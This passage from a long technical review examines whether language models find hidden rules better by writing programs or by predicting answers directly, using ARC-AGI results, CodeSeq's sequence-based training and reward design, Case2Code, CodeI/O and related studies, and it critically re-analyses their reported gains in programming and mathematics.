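Programs could fit the demonstrations and still be wrong. The program methods found a perfect fit for 106 of the 120 tasks, but on at least 38 of those, the fitting programs they submitted failed on a test input. Of the 28 tasks that only direct prediction solved, 27 had a program that reproduced every demonstration. Wang and colleagues had seen a fitting program fail on a single task in 2023, and in Li and colleagues' experiments about 9% of fitting programs failed. The rules in ARC-AGI-2 are more complex, so there are probably more ways for a program to be almost right.

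Better selection would have recovered only some of the losses. The model wrote 16 programs per task, and at least one fitted the demonstrations on 102 to 106 tasks, depending on the run. At least one of the fitting programs was also right on the test inputs for only 71 or 72 of those tasks, which left about thirty where there was no correct program to select.

The programming language also mattered. The 68 tasks come from programs in a small language of 91 grid functions designed by Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues. When they let Gemini write ordinary Python, its sampled programs did better at every budget, and the number of tasks that only direct prediction could solve fell from 28 to 21. Wang and colleagues' results on SyGuS fit this pattern. GPT-4 solved 94.3% of 89 string tasks in Python, while GPT-4o solved 31% of a similar set in the competition's small language.

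Gemini did better when it predicted the grid directly, but it may still have used a rule. It reasons at length before it answers, so it could have worked out the rule in words and then drawn the grid. Li and colleagues used "direct prediction" more narrowly, for a network that produced the grid immediately. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues measured how much scores drop when the rule must be submitted as a program, a requirement that would also lower the score of a person who can solve a puzzle but can't code.

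Programs still had an advantage in efficiency. A system that has found two programs that fit the examples but give different answers can submit both and stop. This saved 38% of the largest budget without lowering the score. Stopping at the first program that fit saved 73% but lost ten tasks.

### Coding agents

By 2026 many of the strongest systems used both approaches. A coding agent is a language model that can write a program, run it and use the result to choose its next step. In Frieder's entry for ARC-AGI-2, coding agents work separately to write and test programs, and another agent, the refiner, then inspects their solutions and can revise the output grids. The system can therefore use the programs as evidence without having to submit what they return.

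The best system in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* also gave its model a tool for checking programs, and scored 56.67% on the semi-private tasks. A smaller model in the same study first predicted a grid by reasoning and then wrote a program. If the program reproduced the demonstrations, the program's output was a good candidate for the second of the two permitted attempts.

Johan Land's solver generates candidate answers in three ways: reasoning in text, looking at an image of the grid, and writing code. A judge model then reads all the reasoning and picks the answers. It can choose an answer that differs from most of the candidates. This matters because several attempts can make the same mistake, as all five did on the border puzzle in the previous section. The solver scored 72.9% on the semi-private tasks, at about $39 per task.

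Symbolica (2026) compared its coding agent with ordinary step-by-step reasoning on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The agent raised Claude Opus 4.5 from 28.2% to 49.6%, GPT-5.2 from 59.8% to 70.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 from 79.0% to 85.3%. These are a company's figures for its own product, and some of the gain may come from extra computation, because the agent could hand parts of a puzzle to sub-agents. The results still seem to contradict the finding that programs lower the score. The likely explanation is that an agent can study a program's failures and revise its approach, while Gemini mostly wrote complete programs without being able to run them first.

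Frieder's agents play the ARC-AGI-3 games by trying a few actions at a time to test a hypothesis about the rules. They keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. This system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, and nobody trained its weights on the test games. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tracked what another agent kept in such files as it moved between tasks. The agent mostly kept general rules and dropped details of particular levels. Its worst mistake was to carry over a fixed number that no longer applied, which it fixed by replacing the number with a parameter. The mistake resembles "keep the numbers above 7", where a constant that fits the examples replaces the real rule.

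Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model was the winning ARC-AGI-2 entry of 2026, with a score of 91.25%, but the reports on it don't describe its method. Faisal writes that all the winning solutions are open source and credits the year's progress to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation". That description could fit almost any system in this section, so the score can't yet count as evidence for either approach.

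### AlexNot and search without a neural network

If stating and checking rules were enough, a system wouldn't need a neural network. Case and Danger built such a system, AlexNot, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. It searches for the program that best compresses the demonstrations, so it rewards both accuracy and brevity, much like the preference for short programs in the first section. It repeatedly alters candidate programs and keeps the better ones. Hand-written pattern-matchers for concepts such as objects and movement guide the search.

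AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, using 30 seconds of an ordinary processor and $0.000035 per task. Case and Danger compare this with the top three private scores of 2025, but those systems were tested on different tasks, and the runner-up scored higher, at 16.53%. AlexNot's cost is still remarkably low, at less than a five-thousandth of NVARC's $0.20.

The pattern-matchers are probably essential. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues also tried an evolutionary search with no language model, and in three runs over 120 tasks it never found a program that fitted all of a task's demonstrations. Nearly all programs built from the 91 functions are useless, so something has to propose promising ones. In most current systems a language model does this, while in AlexNot people did it in advance.

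Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC and scored 31.53%, which they present as evidence that the two approaches work better together. NVARC alone averaged 28.96% in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, where repeated runs of the same configuration varied with a standard deviation of 1.94 points. The combined score is only about 1.3 standard deviations above that average, which is too small a gain to be sure of. Li and colleagues' results are much stronger evidence for combining methods.

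### Can a model reason too long?

A model can also state hypotheses in its reasoning rather than in its answer, but more reasoning isn't always better. In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave models games based on chess, poker, dice and blackjack, with hidden rules added. Models that reasoned at length often did worse at finding the hidden rules than models that didn't. Jin and colleagues attribute this to errors that build up during reasoning. A model may split the problem into the wrong parts, make a mistake within one part, or draw the wrong final conclusion from good intermediate steps. Giving the reasoning more structure improved results without retraining.

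The effect is plausible, because a model that settles on a wrong hypothesis early can spend the rest of its reasoning elaborating that hypothesis. GPT-4 did something similar when it added exceptions to its rules for list functions.

Newer models seem to benefit from longer reasoning, at least on ARC. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, ARC Prize measured Qwen3.8-27B at 22.8% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks with low reasoning effort and 42.4% with very high effort. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 also rose with effort under the Standard harness. This evidence is indirect, because both tests compare different amounts of reasoning without including a no-reasoning condition, and neither requires the model to state a rule. Jin and colleagues' older result therefore shouldn't be assumed to hold for current models, but showing that it no longer holds would require repeating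 their games with those models.

### What a training program could reward

Unlike the solver, a training designer knows the hidden rule, and so can generate as many new inputs as needed and run the model's program on those as well as on the demonstrations. Without this check, reinforcement learning would reward programs that fit every demonstration but fail on the next input, like those that misled Gemini. The new inputs can also make direct prediction a stricter test.

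Puzzle quality also seems to matter more when the model writes a program than when it predicts the answer directly. When Li and colleagues used GPT-4 instead of GPT-4o-mini to write the descriptions from which they built their puzzles, the program-writing model's score rose from 11.1% to 18.8%, while the direct predictor's rose only from 13.5% to 15.3%.

A model that writes programs can also produce some of its own training data. SOAR, which fine-tunes a model on records of its own search for programs, solved 52% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test tasks, according to *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*. A model that predicts answers directly can do something similar if the answers are known. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on 1,036 of the model's own lines of reasoning that had ended in the right grid. This and a better procedure for using the model raised its score from 26.81%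 to 44.03%, but most of the gain came from the procedure.

All of these experiments trained and tested models only on grid puzzles. Li and colleagues found that the two targets produce different skills within ARC, but their results can't show which target would help more with mathematics or ordinary programming.

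## What happened when models were trained on number sequences?

Chen and colleagues built CodeSeq to test whether training on number sequences makes a model better at other tasks. They published two versions in 2025. The March version used only supervised fine-tuning, while the October version had new data, more tests and a stage of reinforcement learning.

### From a sequence to a programming problem

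In the October version, more than 80% of the sequences came from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public catalogue that lists each sequence's terms with formulas and explanations. Most of the rest came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles. Chen and colleagues collected about 270,000 sequences and dropped those with too few terms or too little explanation, which left about 100,000.

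The language model DeepSeek-V3 then turned each sequence into a programming problem with a story and two examples. The program must return the number at a given position in the sequence. For instance, the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, … might become a story about a colony that starts with one cell and doubles every day. Given 5, the program should return 16.

To check the problems, Chen and colleagues then gave OpenAI's o3-mini each story and the positions in its two examples, but not the answers. They kept a problem only if o3-mini got both answers right. About 20,000 problems passed, and half went to each stage of training.

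For supervised fine-tuning, Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 write a program for each problem, then ran the program on five to seven other terms of the sequence. If it got a term wrong, o3-mini explained why and DeepSeek-V3 tried again. Once a program passed, the failed attempts and corrections became part of the reasoning that the model was trained to imitate. This produced 5,487 training samples covering 1,271 kinds of sequence. Chen and colleagues count 3,348 samples with corrections, but their own breakdown by number of corrections gives 4,452. They mixed the samples with Tülu 3, a general collection of instructions and answers, after removing its programming material.

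For reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-R1-7B, attempt each problem 32 times. They kept 1,543 problems with a pass rate of at most 0.46 and an average of 0.28. This suits GRPO, which gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail. With the eight attempts per problem used in training, only about 7% of groups would do so at a pass rate of 0.28. But Llama3-8B, one of the models they trained, was much weaker at these problems than DeepSeek-R1-7B, so more of its groups probably failed completely.

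### Does the story give away the rule?

The check by o3-mini keeps problems that state the rule and removes those that leave the solver to find it. If a problem asks for the fifth number in a sequence and gives no other clue, any answer is possible. In the problem that Chen and colleagues use as an illustration, the answer to the first example is 7, and o3-mini had to reach it from the story and a position. Unless it guessed or recognised the sequence, the story must have included the method for calculating the answer.

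This seems to be deliberate. Chen and colleagues explain that DeepSeek-V3 already had each sequence's mathematical description and only needed to invent a story around it. A model solves such a problem by turning a stated rule into Python, which is closer to deduction than induction.

Many OEIS sequences would be almost impossible to work out from their terms. One task in *Benchmarking Large Language Models with Integer Sequence Generation Tasks* (2024) concerns the primes that have both a square and a cube, which must be different numbers, between them and the next prime. The sequence starts 7, 23, 113. The first term is 7 because 8 (a cube) and 9 (a square) lie between 7 and the next prime, 11. Few people could find that rule from the numbers, but all the leading reasoning models tested got perfect scores on the task. The paper describes the benchmark's tasks as mathematical reasoning and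 code synthesis, which would also describe CodeSeq well.

A task in *Reasoning Core* (2025) comes closer to testing induction. The prompt gives the terms −1, −1, −2, −6, −24, −120, −720, −5040, numbered from 0, and says only that the formula uses one earlier term. The model has to work out that each term after the first is the previous term multiplied by the new term's position.

The scores of leading models also suggest that CodeSeq's stories reveal the rule. Chen and colleagues tested three models on the main task and on predicting the next number from the terms alone:

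| Model | Write the program, given the story | Predict the next number |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 73.2% | 38.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75.7% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.2% | 32.0% |

The paper describes next-number prediction as a simplified version of the main task, yet all three models did far worse on it. We would expect this if the story gives the rule. Some of the gap may also be because the two tests used different sequences and the next-number prompt asked for an immediate answer.

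Chen and colleagues justify their design by arguing that language models represent bare numbers poorly, that many general terms are hard to write as formulas, and that a computer can check a program automatically. They also see testing hypotheses against cases as the core of induction, and their corrected solutions teach a model to test its work. Hypothesis Search relied on the same kind of testing. But programmers with a complete specification also run test cases and fix what fails, so a model can practise testing and fixing its work without finding a rule.

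The best evidence that the training improved induction comes from the next-number test. Training raised Llama3-8B's score from 8% to 33% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 17% to 38%, which matched o3-mini. On a test of 200 questions, these gains are far too large to be due to chance. The questions had no story for the models to rely on, so the models may have become better at finding rules. They may also have become more familiar with OEIS sequences or with the form of answer the test expected.

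Chen and colleagues also cite Qwen2.5-7B's ARC score, which rose from 0% to 0.9%, but this is very weak evidence of a general skill. A more useful experiment would give models the story without the two examples. If their scores hardly fell, they would not be inferring the rule from observations.

### A bonus for hard problems

In the reinforcement-learning stage, Chen and colleagues wanted success on hard problems to earn more. Let *s* be a problem's pass rate in the 32 trial attempts. While reasoning, the model also makes up *n* test cases of its own, of which *c* are right. The reward is

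$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the answer has the wrong format} \\ 0 & \text{if the program fails any test} \\ -\lambda \log(s + \epsilon) + (1-\lambda)\dfrac{c}{n} & \text{if the program passes every test} \end{cases}$$

Chen and colleagues set λ to 0.9, and ε is a small number that keeps the reward finite when *s* is zero. If we use natural logarithms and ignore ε, a correct program for a problem with a pass rate of 0.28 earns a reward of −0.9 × ln 0.28 ≈ 1.15. At a pass rate of 0.46, it earns about 0.70. The model's own test cases can add up to 0.1 to either reward. Without them, the harder problem earns 64% more.

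GRPO cancels most of this bonus. It compares attempts at the same problem, and all of them have the same *s*. Suppose that every passing attempt earns *b*, every other attempt earns 0, and *k* of the *G* attempts pass. The mean reward is *bk*/*G* and the standard deviation is *b*√(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G*. A passing attempt's advantage is then

$$\frac{b - bk/G}{b\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}.$$

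The bonus *b* has disappeared, so if two of eight attempts pass, each passing attempt gets an advantage of √3 ≈ 1.73, whether its reward was 1.15 or 0.70.

The harder problem may even get about 10% less weight, other things being equal. Bay and Yearick's formula for large groups gives a problem with pass rate *p* a weight proportional to √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 0.449 at a pass rate of 0.28 and 0.498 at 0.46.

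The bonus cancels out exactly only if all passing attempts earn the same reward and all others earn zero. An answer in the wrong format earns −1, which leaves some of the bonus in place. If two attempts pass, five fail and one has the wrong format, each passing attempt gets an advantage of 1.51 on the harder problem and 1.31 on the easier one, ignoring the model's own test cases.

Those test cases also make rewards differ, which matters most when every program passes. Suppose all eight programs are correct, but four attempts got all their own test cases right and four got only half right. The rewards differ by just 0.05, but dividing by the standard deviation produces advantages of +1 and −1. GRPO then trains the model only on writing correct test cases.

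All of this depends on dividing by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Dr. GRPO, which omits that step. Under Dr. GRPO, two passes in eight would give advantages of 0.86 on the harder problem and 0.52 on the easier one, preserving the full 64% difference.

Chen and colleagues say only that they used GRPO, and the paper they cite for it is about a different method, group robust preference optimization. However, they trained with the open-source software verl. According to verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, users have to switch off the division and one other option to get Dr. GRPO. Chen and colleagues list that other option as on, so they very probably used ordinary GRPO, with the division.

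### Results of the October version

The table gives the main results. "Sequences" is the share of programs that were correct across 32 attempts at each of 200 new sequence problems. HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench are programming tests. MMLU has exam questions from many subjects, BBH has difficult reasoning tasks, and GaoKao has questions from China's college entrance exam.

| Model and training | Sequences | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench | MMLU | BBH | GaoKao |
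|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, untrained | 9.27 | 59.15 | 63.81 | 11.26 | 62.23 | 46.40 | 45.80 |
| SFT | 13.44 | 65.24 | 65.79 | 15.14 | 62.34 | 47.44 | 45.48 |
| RL | 40.35 | 62.80 | 67.29 | 14.33 | 62.42 | 46.14 | 45.62 |
| SFT, then RL | 44.22 | 65.85 | 68.45 | 16.14 | 63.19 | 48.15 | 45.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 26.89 | 82.31 | 71.59 | 41.97 | 75.49 | 64.80 | 75.75 |
| SFT | 36.42 | 83.45 | 73.93 | 43.42 | 74.96 | 64.48 | 76.72 |
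| RL | 63.36 | 83.73 | 73.51 | 42.33 | 75.12 | 64.89 | 76.81 |
| SFT, then RL | 69.55 | 86.13 | 75.49 | 43.89 | 75.56 | 66.60 | 77.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, untrained | 38.04 | 89.02 | 83.27 | 59.51 | 84.26 | 84.42 | 90.48 |
| SFT | 39.82 | 90.52 | 85.33 | 61.32 | 83.89 | 84.72 | 90.52 |
| RL | 68.26 | 92.03 | 84.54 | 62.36 | 83.77 | 84.95 | 90.85 |
| SFT, then RL | 75.23 | 92.37 | 85.59 | 62.60 | 84.01 | 85.05 | 90.87 |

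("Untrained" means before any training on CodeSeq.)

Training raised the models' scores on number-sequence problems by 35 to 43 points, with most of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. It took little compute, with each stage taking at most five hours on eight graphics processors for Llama3-8B. After both stages, Qwen2.5-7B solved more of the sequence problems than DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model.

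The gains on code are much smaller, averaging 3.8 points after both stages. Many are too small to be convincing on their own, but all nine are positive, so the training probably improved the models' programming. Chen and colleagues call code a "close" domain, which is fair because the models had to answer the sequence problems in Python.

They also compare their models with larger ones. On HumanEval, the trained Qwen2.5-7B scored 86.13% and DeepSeek-R1-32B scored 85.22%, a difference of only one or two problems. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5-7B was already well ahead of DeepSeek-R1-32B before training, by 41.97% to 24.33%.

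### What produced the gains?

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in several other ways:

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Sequences | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.89 | 82.31 | 71.59 | 41.97 |
| SFT, full method | 36.42 | 83.45 | 73.93 | 43.42 |
| SFT, no corrections | 27.33 | 80.78 | 72.08 | 42.13 |
| SFT, no Tülu 3 | 34.33 | 81.55 | 73.14 | 37.67 |
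| SFT, Tülu 3 only | 25.92 | 80.03 | 71.48 | 41.87 |
| RL, full method | 63.36 | 83.73 | 73.51 | 42.33 |
| RL, no pass-rate term | 30.60 | 82.31 | 72.82 | 41.92 |
| RL, no test-case term | 62.95 | 83.07 | 73.03 | 41.83 |
| RL, reward of 1 or 0 | 61.89 | 81.55 | 72.94 | 41.75 |
| RL with DAPO | 62.22 | 82.31 | 71.80 | 42.06 |
| DPO | 27.90 | 81.44 | 74.71 | 42.21 |

Nearly all of the improvement from supervised fine-tuning came from the corrections. Without them, the score on sequences rose by less than half a point. When Chen and colleagues compared sets of 630 samples each, samples with more corrections helped more, with diminishing returns. Models seem to learn more from seeing how a wrong program fails and how to fix it than from seeing solutions without corrections.

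In reinforcement learning, removing the pass-rate term cut the score on sequences from 63.36% to 30.60%. Chen and colleagues conclude that this term is important, but by their formula, removing it also means that a correct program earns at most 0.1, while a formatting mistake is still penalized by 1. Suppose two programs pass and earn 0.1 each, five fail and earn 0, and one answer has the wrong format. The passing programs get an advantage of 0.58, and the failing ones also get a positive advantage, 0.29. Training then makes the failing programs more likely because they have the right format.

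The version that gives a reward of 1 for a correct program and 0 for anything else is a fairer test of the bonus. It scored 61.89%, about 1.5 points below the full method, or three of the 200 test problems. This is consistent with the cancellation shown above. The elaborate reward may help a little, but almost all of the gain comes from training with a right-or-wrong reward on problems of suitable difficulty.

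The evidence for the exact difficulty limit is also unclear. Chen and colleagues say that raising the limit from 0.46 to 0.5, which added about 200 problems, lowered Llama3-8B's score on sequences to 41.89%. But their main table lists 40.35% for RL alone, so the higher limit did better unless the 41.89% also included supervised fine-tuning.

The table also casts doubt on whether learning to solve sequence problems made the models better programmers, because sequence and programming scores did not consistently rise together. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups in which all attempts succeed or all fail, raised the sequence score by 35 points but no programming score by more than 0.21. Training with the simple right-or-wrong reward also raised the sequence score by 35 points, while scores on HumanEval and LiveCodeBench fell slightly. DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers,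 added only one point on sequences, but its gain of 3.12 points on MBPP was the largest in the table.

The comparison with Tülu 3 alone shows that general instruction data did not cause the gains from supervised fine-tuning. But Chen and colleagues had removed its programming material, and they did not train a comparison model on the same number of ordinary programming problems with corrections. Such a model might have gained just as much on code. (Benchmark questions in a model's original training data can also distort results, a problem that a later section takes up.)

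### Preserving other abilities

Chen and colleagues say they wanted the three out-of-domain tests to show only that CodeSeq does no harm, and their results support this. After both stages, scores changed by between −0.25 and +1.80 points, and the largest drop after either stage alone was about half a point. This result is useful because training on a narrow task can damage a model's other abilities.

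These results are not evidence that training on number sequences improves general reasoning. Six of the nine changes after both stages were smaller than one point. Chen and colleagues did not run the out-of-domain tests on the models trained with Tülu 3 alone or without corrections, so there is no way to tell which part of the training caused the few larger gains. They also predict that training on sequences will transfer naturally to mathematics, but none of their seven benchmarks is devoted to mathematics.

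Chen and colleagues do claim wider improvements. They report that the developers of two well-known open models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with more than 200 billion, used CodeSeq in training, and that the models' average scores on more than ten reasoning benchmarks rose by 2.1 points and nearly 1 point, respectively. They don't name the models or give the individual scores, so this is weak evidence.

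### The March version

The earlier paper made a stronger claim. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Code-Driven Inductive Synthesis*, reported "excellent transfer effects" on the same three out-of-domain benchmarks. They used 9,242 training samples, all based on OEIS, with o1-preview in the role that o3-mini later took. There was no reinforcement learning. The table shows the March results beside those of the October version's supervised fine-tuning, with each score before and after training:

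| Model and test | March | October, SFT only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, HumanEval | 56.70 → 57.32 | 59.15 → 65.24 |
| Llama3-8B, MBPP | 63.81 → 65.79 | 63.81 → 65.79 |
| Llama3-8B, MMLU | 51.80 → 60.62 | 62.23 → 62.34 |
| Llama3-8B, BBH | 63.03 → 64.40 | 46.40 → 47.44 |
| Llama3-8B, GaoKao | 29.64 → 29.71 | 45.80 → 45.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 71.34 → 78.05 | 82.31 → 83.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MBPP | 71.59 → 73.93 | 71.59 → 73.93 |
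| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 68.23 → 70.74 | 75.49 → 74.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BBH | 66.05 → 69.70 | 64.80 → 64.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GaoKao | 63.29 → 63.77 | 75.75 → 76.72 |

HumanEval has 164 problems, so each is worth 0.61 points. In March, Llama3-8B's gain of 0.62 points equals one problem, and Qwen2.5-7B's gain of 6.71 points equals eleven. If we treat the scores before and after training as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 5.5 points for Llama and 4.8 for Qwen. Even Qwen's gain is then only 1.4 standard errors, which could be due to chance.

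That calculation is too strict, because the models attempted the same problems before and after training. The significance of the gain depends on how many individual results changed. If Qwen solved 11 new problems and lost none, chance would be an unlikely explanation. If it solved 21 new ones and lost 10, the gain would be about two standard errors, close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. The paper gives only the totals, so either is possible.

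Llama3-8B's gain of 8.82 points on MMLU, the most striking March result, probably reflects how the test was set up more than any new ability. The model's starting score of 51.80% was suspiciously low. In October the same model scored 62.23% without any CodeSeq training, higher than the trained model's 60.62% in March, and supervised fine-tuning then added only 0.11 points. The untrained model may, for example, have lost marks in March for answers that the scoring program could not read.

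The March comparisons complicate that explanation. Training on Tülu 3 alone left the MMLU score at 51.91%, although Tülu 3 should also help a model answer in the requested form. CodeSeq without Tülu 3 reached 54.14%, and the mixture without corrections only 50.88%. The jump appeared only with the full mixture, and it did not recur in October.

Other starting scores also changed a lot between the two versions, even though both used OpenCompass for evaluation. Llama3-8B's starting score fell by 16.6 points on BBH and rose by 16.2 on GaoKao. Both changes are much larger than any improvement that Chen and colleagues attributed to training in the March version, so small gains in either version deserve caution.

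The MBPP scores, by contrast, are identical in both versions to two decimal places, for both models, before and after training. The scores before training could easily match if the test settings stayed the same. The scores after training would be very unlikely to match, because the October version used different training samples and a tenth of the learning rate. The October paper most likely reused the March figures. If so, its MBPP scores for supervised fine-tuning come from models trained on the older data.

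## Does training on rule-finding improve mathematics and code?

Finding a rule usually means proposing a hypothesis, checking it against the observations and revising it when it fails. Mathematicians and programmers do this too. To find the last digit of 7<sup>2026</sup>, we can compute the first few powers and notice that their last digits repeat in the cycle 7, 9, 3, 1. Since 2026 is two more than a multiple of four, the answer is 9. A programmer does something similar when she looks for what the inputs that crash her program have in common. If training on puzzles makes a model better at this, it could plausibly improve the model's mathematics and code.

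Most mathematics and programming problems state their rules. In a problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, Jen picks four numbers from 1 to 10 and a lottery draws four. She wins a prize if at least two match and the grand prize if all four do. The task is to find the probability that she won the grand prize, given that she won a prize. Of the 210 possible draws, 115 win a prize and one wins the grand prize, so the answer is 1/115. The solver needs to count carefully but doesn't have to infer a rule from examples. Programming tests also usually describe what the program should do.

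Puzzles could also help for reasons unrelated to induction. *RLVE* (2025), which introduces 400 kinds of automatically checked training problems, argues that even working through a simple recursive function by hand can involve breaking a problem into parts, checking results and backtracking. These skills are useful in mathematics, but a model could learn them just as well from deductive puzzles.

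### Case2Code: recovering programs from examples

In *Case2Code*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models to recover programs from their inputs and outputs. In a very easy case, the model sees that a function turns 1 into 6, 2 into 7 and 3 into 8, and has to write a function that adds 5. In another, it has to work out how to turn "john Smith" into "Smith, John".

The team started with about 2.3 million Python functions from a public collection of code. A small language model, InternLM2-7B, read each function and wrote example inputs. The team then ran the function on those inputs to get the outputs, so the input-output pairs are correct even if the model is weak. After discarding some functions, such as those whose output never changed, the team had 1.3 million left and set aside 500 for testing.

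Training clearly improved rule-finding itself. Llama3-8B recovered 29.2% of the test functions before training, with four worked examples in the prompt, and about 45% afterwards. GPT-4 recovered 43.6% without this training. Some of these functions may be easier to infer than they seem, because the model sees the input names, and a name like "radius" reveals part of the rule.

The effect on ordinary programming tests is less clear. Each cell below shows the score without Case2Code training, then the score with it. In the rows with programming instructions, both models trained on those instructions, and only the second also trained on Case2Code.

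| Model | Data mixed with Case2Code | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B-Base | None | 31.1 → 44.5 | 51.4 → 56.0 |
| InternLM2-7B-Base | Ordinary text and code | 31.1 → 43.9 | 51.4 → 58.4 |
| InternLM2-7B | None | 39.0 → 43.3 | 56.8 → 54.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | Ordinary text and code | 39.0 → 47.6 | 56.8 → 58.4 |
| InternLM2-7B | Programming instructions | 49.4 → 64.6 | 58.0 → 63.4 |
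| Llama3-8B | None | 35.4 → 43.2 | 59.1 → 50.6 |
| Llama3-8B | Ordinary text and code | 35.4 → 47.6 | 59.1 → 55.6 |
| Llama3-8B | Programming instructions | 49.8 → 64.8 | 57.6 → 71.2 |

HumanEval scores rose in all eight comparisons, but MBPP scores fell in three. The test setup may explain the difference. For models without instruction training, the MBPP prompt included four worked examples and the HumanEval prompt had none, so these models had to guess what kind of answer to give on HumanEval. Training on Case2Code teaches a model to answer a request with a working function, and this alone could raise HumanEval scores without helping on MBPP.

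That explanation doesn't work for the rows with programming instructions, where the comparison model had also learned to answer requests. Both models gained about 15 points on HumanEval, or 25 problems, which is nearly three standard errors. These rows are the best evidence that Case2Code makes models better programmers.

The improvement might come from induction or just from seeing more Python. Shao and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on the same functions without the inputs and outputs, mixed with ordinary text and code. The resulting model scored 38.4% on HumanEval, compared with 47.6% after training on the full data and 35.4% before training. So the code itself accounts for only about 3 of the 12 points gained. But the team also removed the written requests, so the other 9 points could come from induction or from practice at answering requests.

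In another experiment, the team cut the number of request styles in the training data from about ten to one. The model recovered functions about as well as before but did much worse on ordinary programming tests, which suggests that the requests matter. If better induction were the main cause of the programming gains, we would expect the two scores to move together. They did not here, and they often did not in the CodeSeq experiments.

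### CodeI/O: predicting what a program does

*CodeIO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also trains models on programs, inputs and outputs, but it gives them the program. The model has to predict the output for a given input, or find an input that would produce a given output, and explain its reasoning in ordinary English. If the program adds 5, the model might have to give the output for 3 or the input that produces 9.

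CodeI/O trains a different kind of reasoning from Case2Code, although their data look similar. *Unveiling the Magic of Code Reasoning through Hypothesis Decomposition and Amendment* (2025) classifies writing a program from examples as induction, predicting an output as deduction and predicting an input as abduction. A model trained on CodeI/O always sees the rule, so any improvement in its mathematics is weak evidence about the value of induction.

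Later projects have also trained models to follow a program rather than discover one. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two of them. The Code World Model learned partly from step-by-step records of Python programs running, and ExecVerify rewards a model for predicting the next statement to run and the values of variables.

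Training on code can also affect mathematical ability without puzzles. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* reports 3,331 experiments in which researchers damaged the structure or meaning of code in the training data. Damage to the structure hurt models more, especially on mathematics and programming tests. When a puzzle consists of code, a fair comparison model should therefore train on the same code without the puzzle, as in the control experiment for Case2Code.

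### Training induction by itself

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond 'Aha!'*, trained three models, one each on deduction, induction and abduction, so we can compare their effects. The deductive puzzles (logical formulas) and the abductive ones (working backwards from a goal) resemble those of Cao and colleagues.

In the inductive puzzles, the model fills a gap in a sequence that follows a repeating cycle of operations. For instance, 3, 5, 10, 12, 24, ? alternates between adding 2 and doubling, so the missing number is 26. Cycles can have up to seven operations, but training used only the two easiest levels. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on 400 of these puzzles and the 32-billion-parameter model on 4,000. The reward depended on whether the model found the missing number and formatted its answer correctly, not on whether it stated the rule.

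The table gives the average score on five mathematics benchmarks and the score on LiveCodeBench. The last row shows a model trained on ordinary mathematics problems instead of puzzles.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Instruct | 7B, maths | 7B, code | 32B, maths | 32B, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8 | 25.7 | 46.9 | 39.5 |
| Induction | 39.8 | 27.0 | 49.6 | 41.7 |
| Deduction | 39.9 | 25.8 | 51.2 | 42.1 |
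| Abduction | 39.4 | 26.8 | 49.3 | 41.1 |
| The three puzzle models merged | 41.0 | 26.0 | 51.3 | 41.8 |
| Mathematics problems | 41.2 | 25.1 | 50.3 | 41.8 |

(The paper also gives 37.5 as the 32B model's starting score on code, but only 39.5 fits its published overall average.)

Induction training raised mathematics scores by 1.0 point in the smaller model and 2.7 in the larger one, and code scores by 1.3 and 2.2. Many of the gains on individual benchmarks are tiny. On the 500 competition problems in MATH-500, the smaller model solved ten more and the larger one fourteen more, gains of about one standard error or less. But scores rose on every benchmark at both sizes, including a science test, so the training probably helped a little.

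The benefit doesn't seem to be specific to induction, though. In mathematics, deduction training helped the smaller model about as much as induction training did, and it helped the larger model more (4.3 points versus 2.7). In code, induction training did better with the smaller model and deduction training with the larger one. We would expect this if most of the benefit came from something that all three kinds of practice share, such as checking one's work or putting the answer in the right place.

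Training on mathematics also worked better than training on induction, with gains of 2.4 and 3.4 points. The two methods used different amounts of data, so the comparison is rough.

Hu and colleagues then merged the parameters of the three puzzle models, using weights of 1.0 for deduction, 0.2 for induction and 0.1 for abduction because this combination performed best. The result is mostly the deduction model, and at the larger size it beat that model by only 0.1 points in mathematics. After training on mathematics problems, the merged model scored about 2 points higher than a model that had only the mathematics training. Training on puzzles may therefore help prepare a model for mathematics, but the merged model had more training in total, and the lead can't be credited to induction.

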